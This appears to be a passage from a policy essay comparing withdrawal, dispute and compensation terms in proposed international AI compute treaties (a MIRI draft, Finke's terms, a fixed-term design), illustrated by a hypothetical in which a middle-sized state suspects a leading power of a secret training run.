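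The general law of treaties already offers something close to this. Article 60 of the Vienna Convention allows each of the other parties to suspend the treaty for itself if one party's serious breach radically changes every other party's position. If a draft did not mention suspension, governments would be left to argue about that rule during an emergency.

The draft sends disputes to the Executive Council. The Chemical Weapons Convention also encourages parties to take disputes to the International Court of Justice where appropriate, but Scher and colleagues did not copy that provision. An independent panel, chosen by parties outside the Council, could decide whether a departing state's complaint was true.

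Scher and colleagues set deadlines of hours and days because they fear that AI could advance faster than a tribunal could review a case. But the limits would still apply during the review, so a panel that reported within two months, during a twelve-month notice period, would add little danger. The risk would be greater if the panel could let a state leave and keep its chips, because a wrong decision might be impossible to reverse. A power to forbid the exit, however, could trap a state in the agreement. It would be safer to let the panel establish the facts and set the terms of departure, such as compensation. Governments would still hesitate to show it their intelligence.

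Scher and colleagues note that the US government would have to pay the owners of any chips it seized at home. Article XV has no comparable payment for a departing country. A fund could pay that country the market value of its chips, with little danger as long as the ban on exports to non-members held. If smugglers could get around the ban, the country could use the coalition's money to buy replacements.

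The other members could also let the departing state rent computing power from monitored data centres abroad. The draft allows non-members to use members' chips remotely but does not entitle them to it. A right to rent would keep existing AI available to the state's hospitals and businesses. It would become riskier if models improved, because inspectors can recognise a forbidden training run more easily than dangerous research by an existing model. Payment and access would also reduce what a state loses by leaving, so more states might leave, though this matters less for safety if they leave without their chips.

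### Hypothetical: Country M suspects a leading party

Suppose an agreement enters into force on 1 January 2030. Country M, a middle-sized state without nuclear weapons, has one large cluster of 20,000 H100 chips. The chips would have cost about $625 million at MIRI's 2025 prices and could perform 10²⁴ operations in roughly fourteen hours.

On 1 January 2033, a whistleblower tells M that Leader A, one of the two Council members, has begun a three-month training run at a secret site. The run will finish on 1 April. M is right to believe this but cannot prove it.

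Under the MIRI terms, M complains the same day. Leader A must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days, and on 6 January it denies everything. M requests an inspection, which needs the consent of both Council members, and Leader A refuses. The Council cannot formally find a violation either, since that also requires consensus.

M's best chance is to take its evidence to Leader B, the other Council member, whose intelligence agencies may be able to confirm it. If Leader B is convinced, it may impose sanctions or take Protective Actions without waiting for the Council. Article XII gives M the same right, but attacking a nuclear-armed superpower's data centre would be foolish. If the two leaders were cheating together, M would have nobody to turn to.

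M could also give notice on 6 January 2033. Its withdrawal would take effect a year later, nine months after the forbidden run had finished, so leaving would not stop the violation. It would also punish M, which by then would have shipped its chips to a place Leader A had approved or disabled them in front of inspectors who might include Leader A's officials.

Under Finke's terms, M gives notice on the same day, citing the secret run as an extraordinary event. Its withdrawal takes effect on 6 May 2033, and it keeps its cluster. But Leader A finished training five weeks earlier, and with one cluster M could hardly catch up with a superpower. M's exit would have more effect if other countries left with it, though that might end the agreement and start the race it was meant to prevent. Finke does not design an inspection system, so M's chances of proving its case would depend on what inspections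 the parties had added.

Suppose the parties keep MIRI's limits and inspectors but adopt a fixed five-year term. No party may leave early, and renewal needs the consent of both leaders and a majority of the other parties. M remains bound until 1 January 2035, twenty-one months after Leader A's run ends. Before the vote, M can look for allies and make its vote for renewal conditional on an inspection. That may win a fairer agreement for the next five years, but it comes too late to stop Leader A's run.

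| Terms | When M is free to leave | M's cluster | M's main leverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 6 January 2034, still subject to Protective Actions | Removed or disabled | Persuading Leader B |
| Finke | 6 May 2033 | Kept | Leaving, perhaps with others |
| Fixed-term design | 1 January 2035 | Kept under inspection | Its vote on renewal |

None of the three sets of terms lets M leave before 1 April. Even an immediate right to leave would not stop Leader A, so M most needs an inspection that Leader A cannot block. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's rule, Leader A could not vote on M's request, and the inspection would go ahead unless Leader B opposed it. The MIRI draft requires access within 24 hours once the Council calls for an inspection, so a team could reach the site by about 8 January. Leader A could still turn it away, but the other parties would then have good reason to believe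 M while most of the run was still to come.
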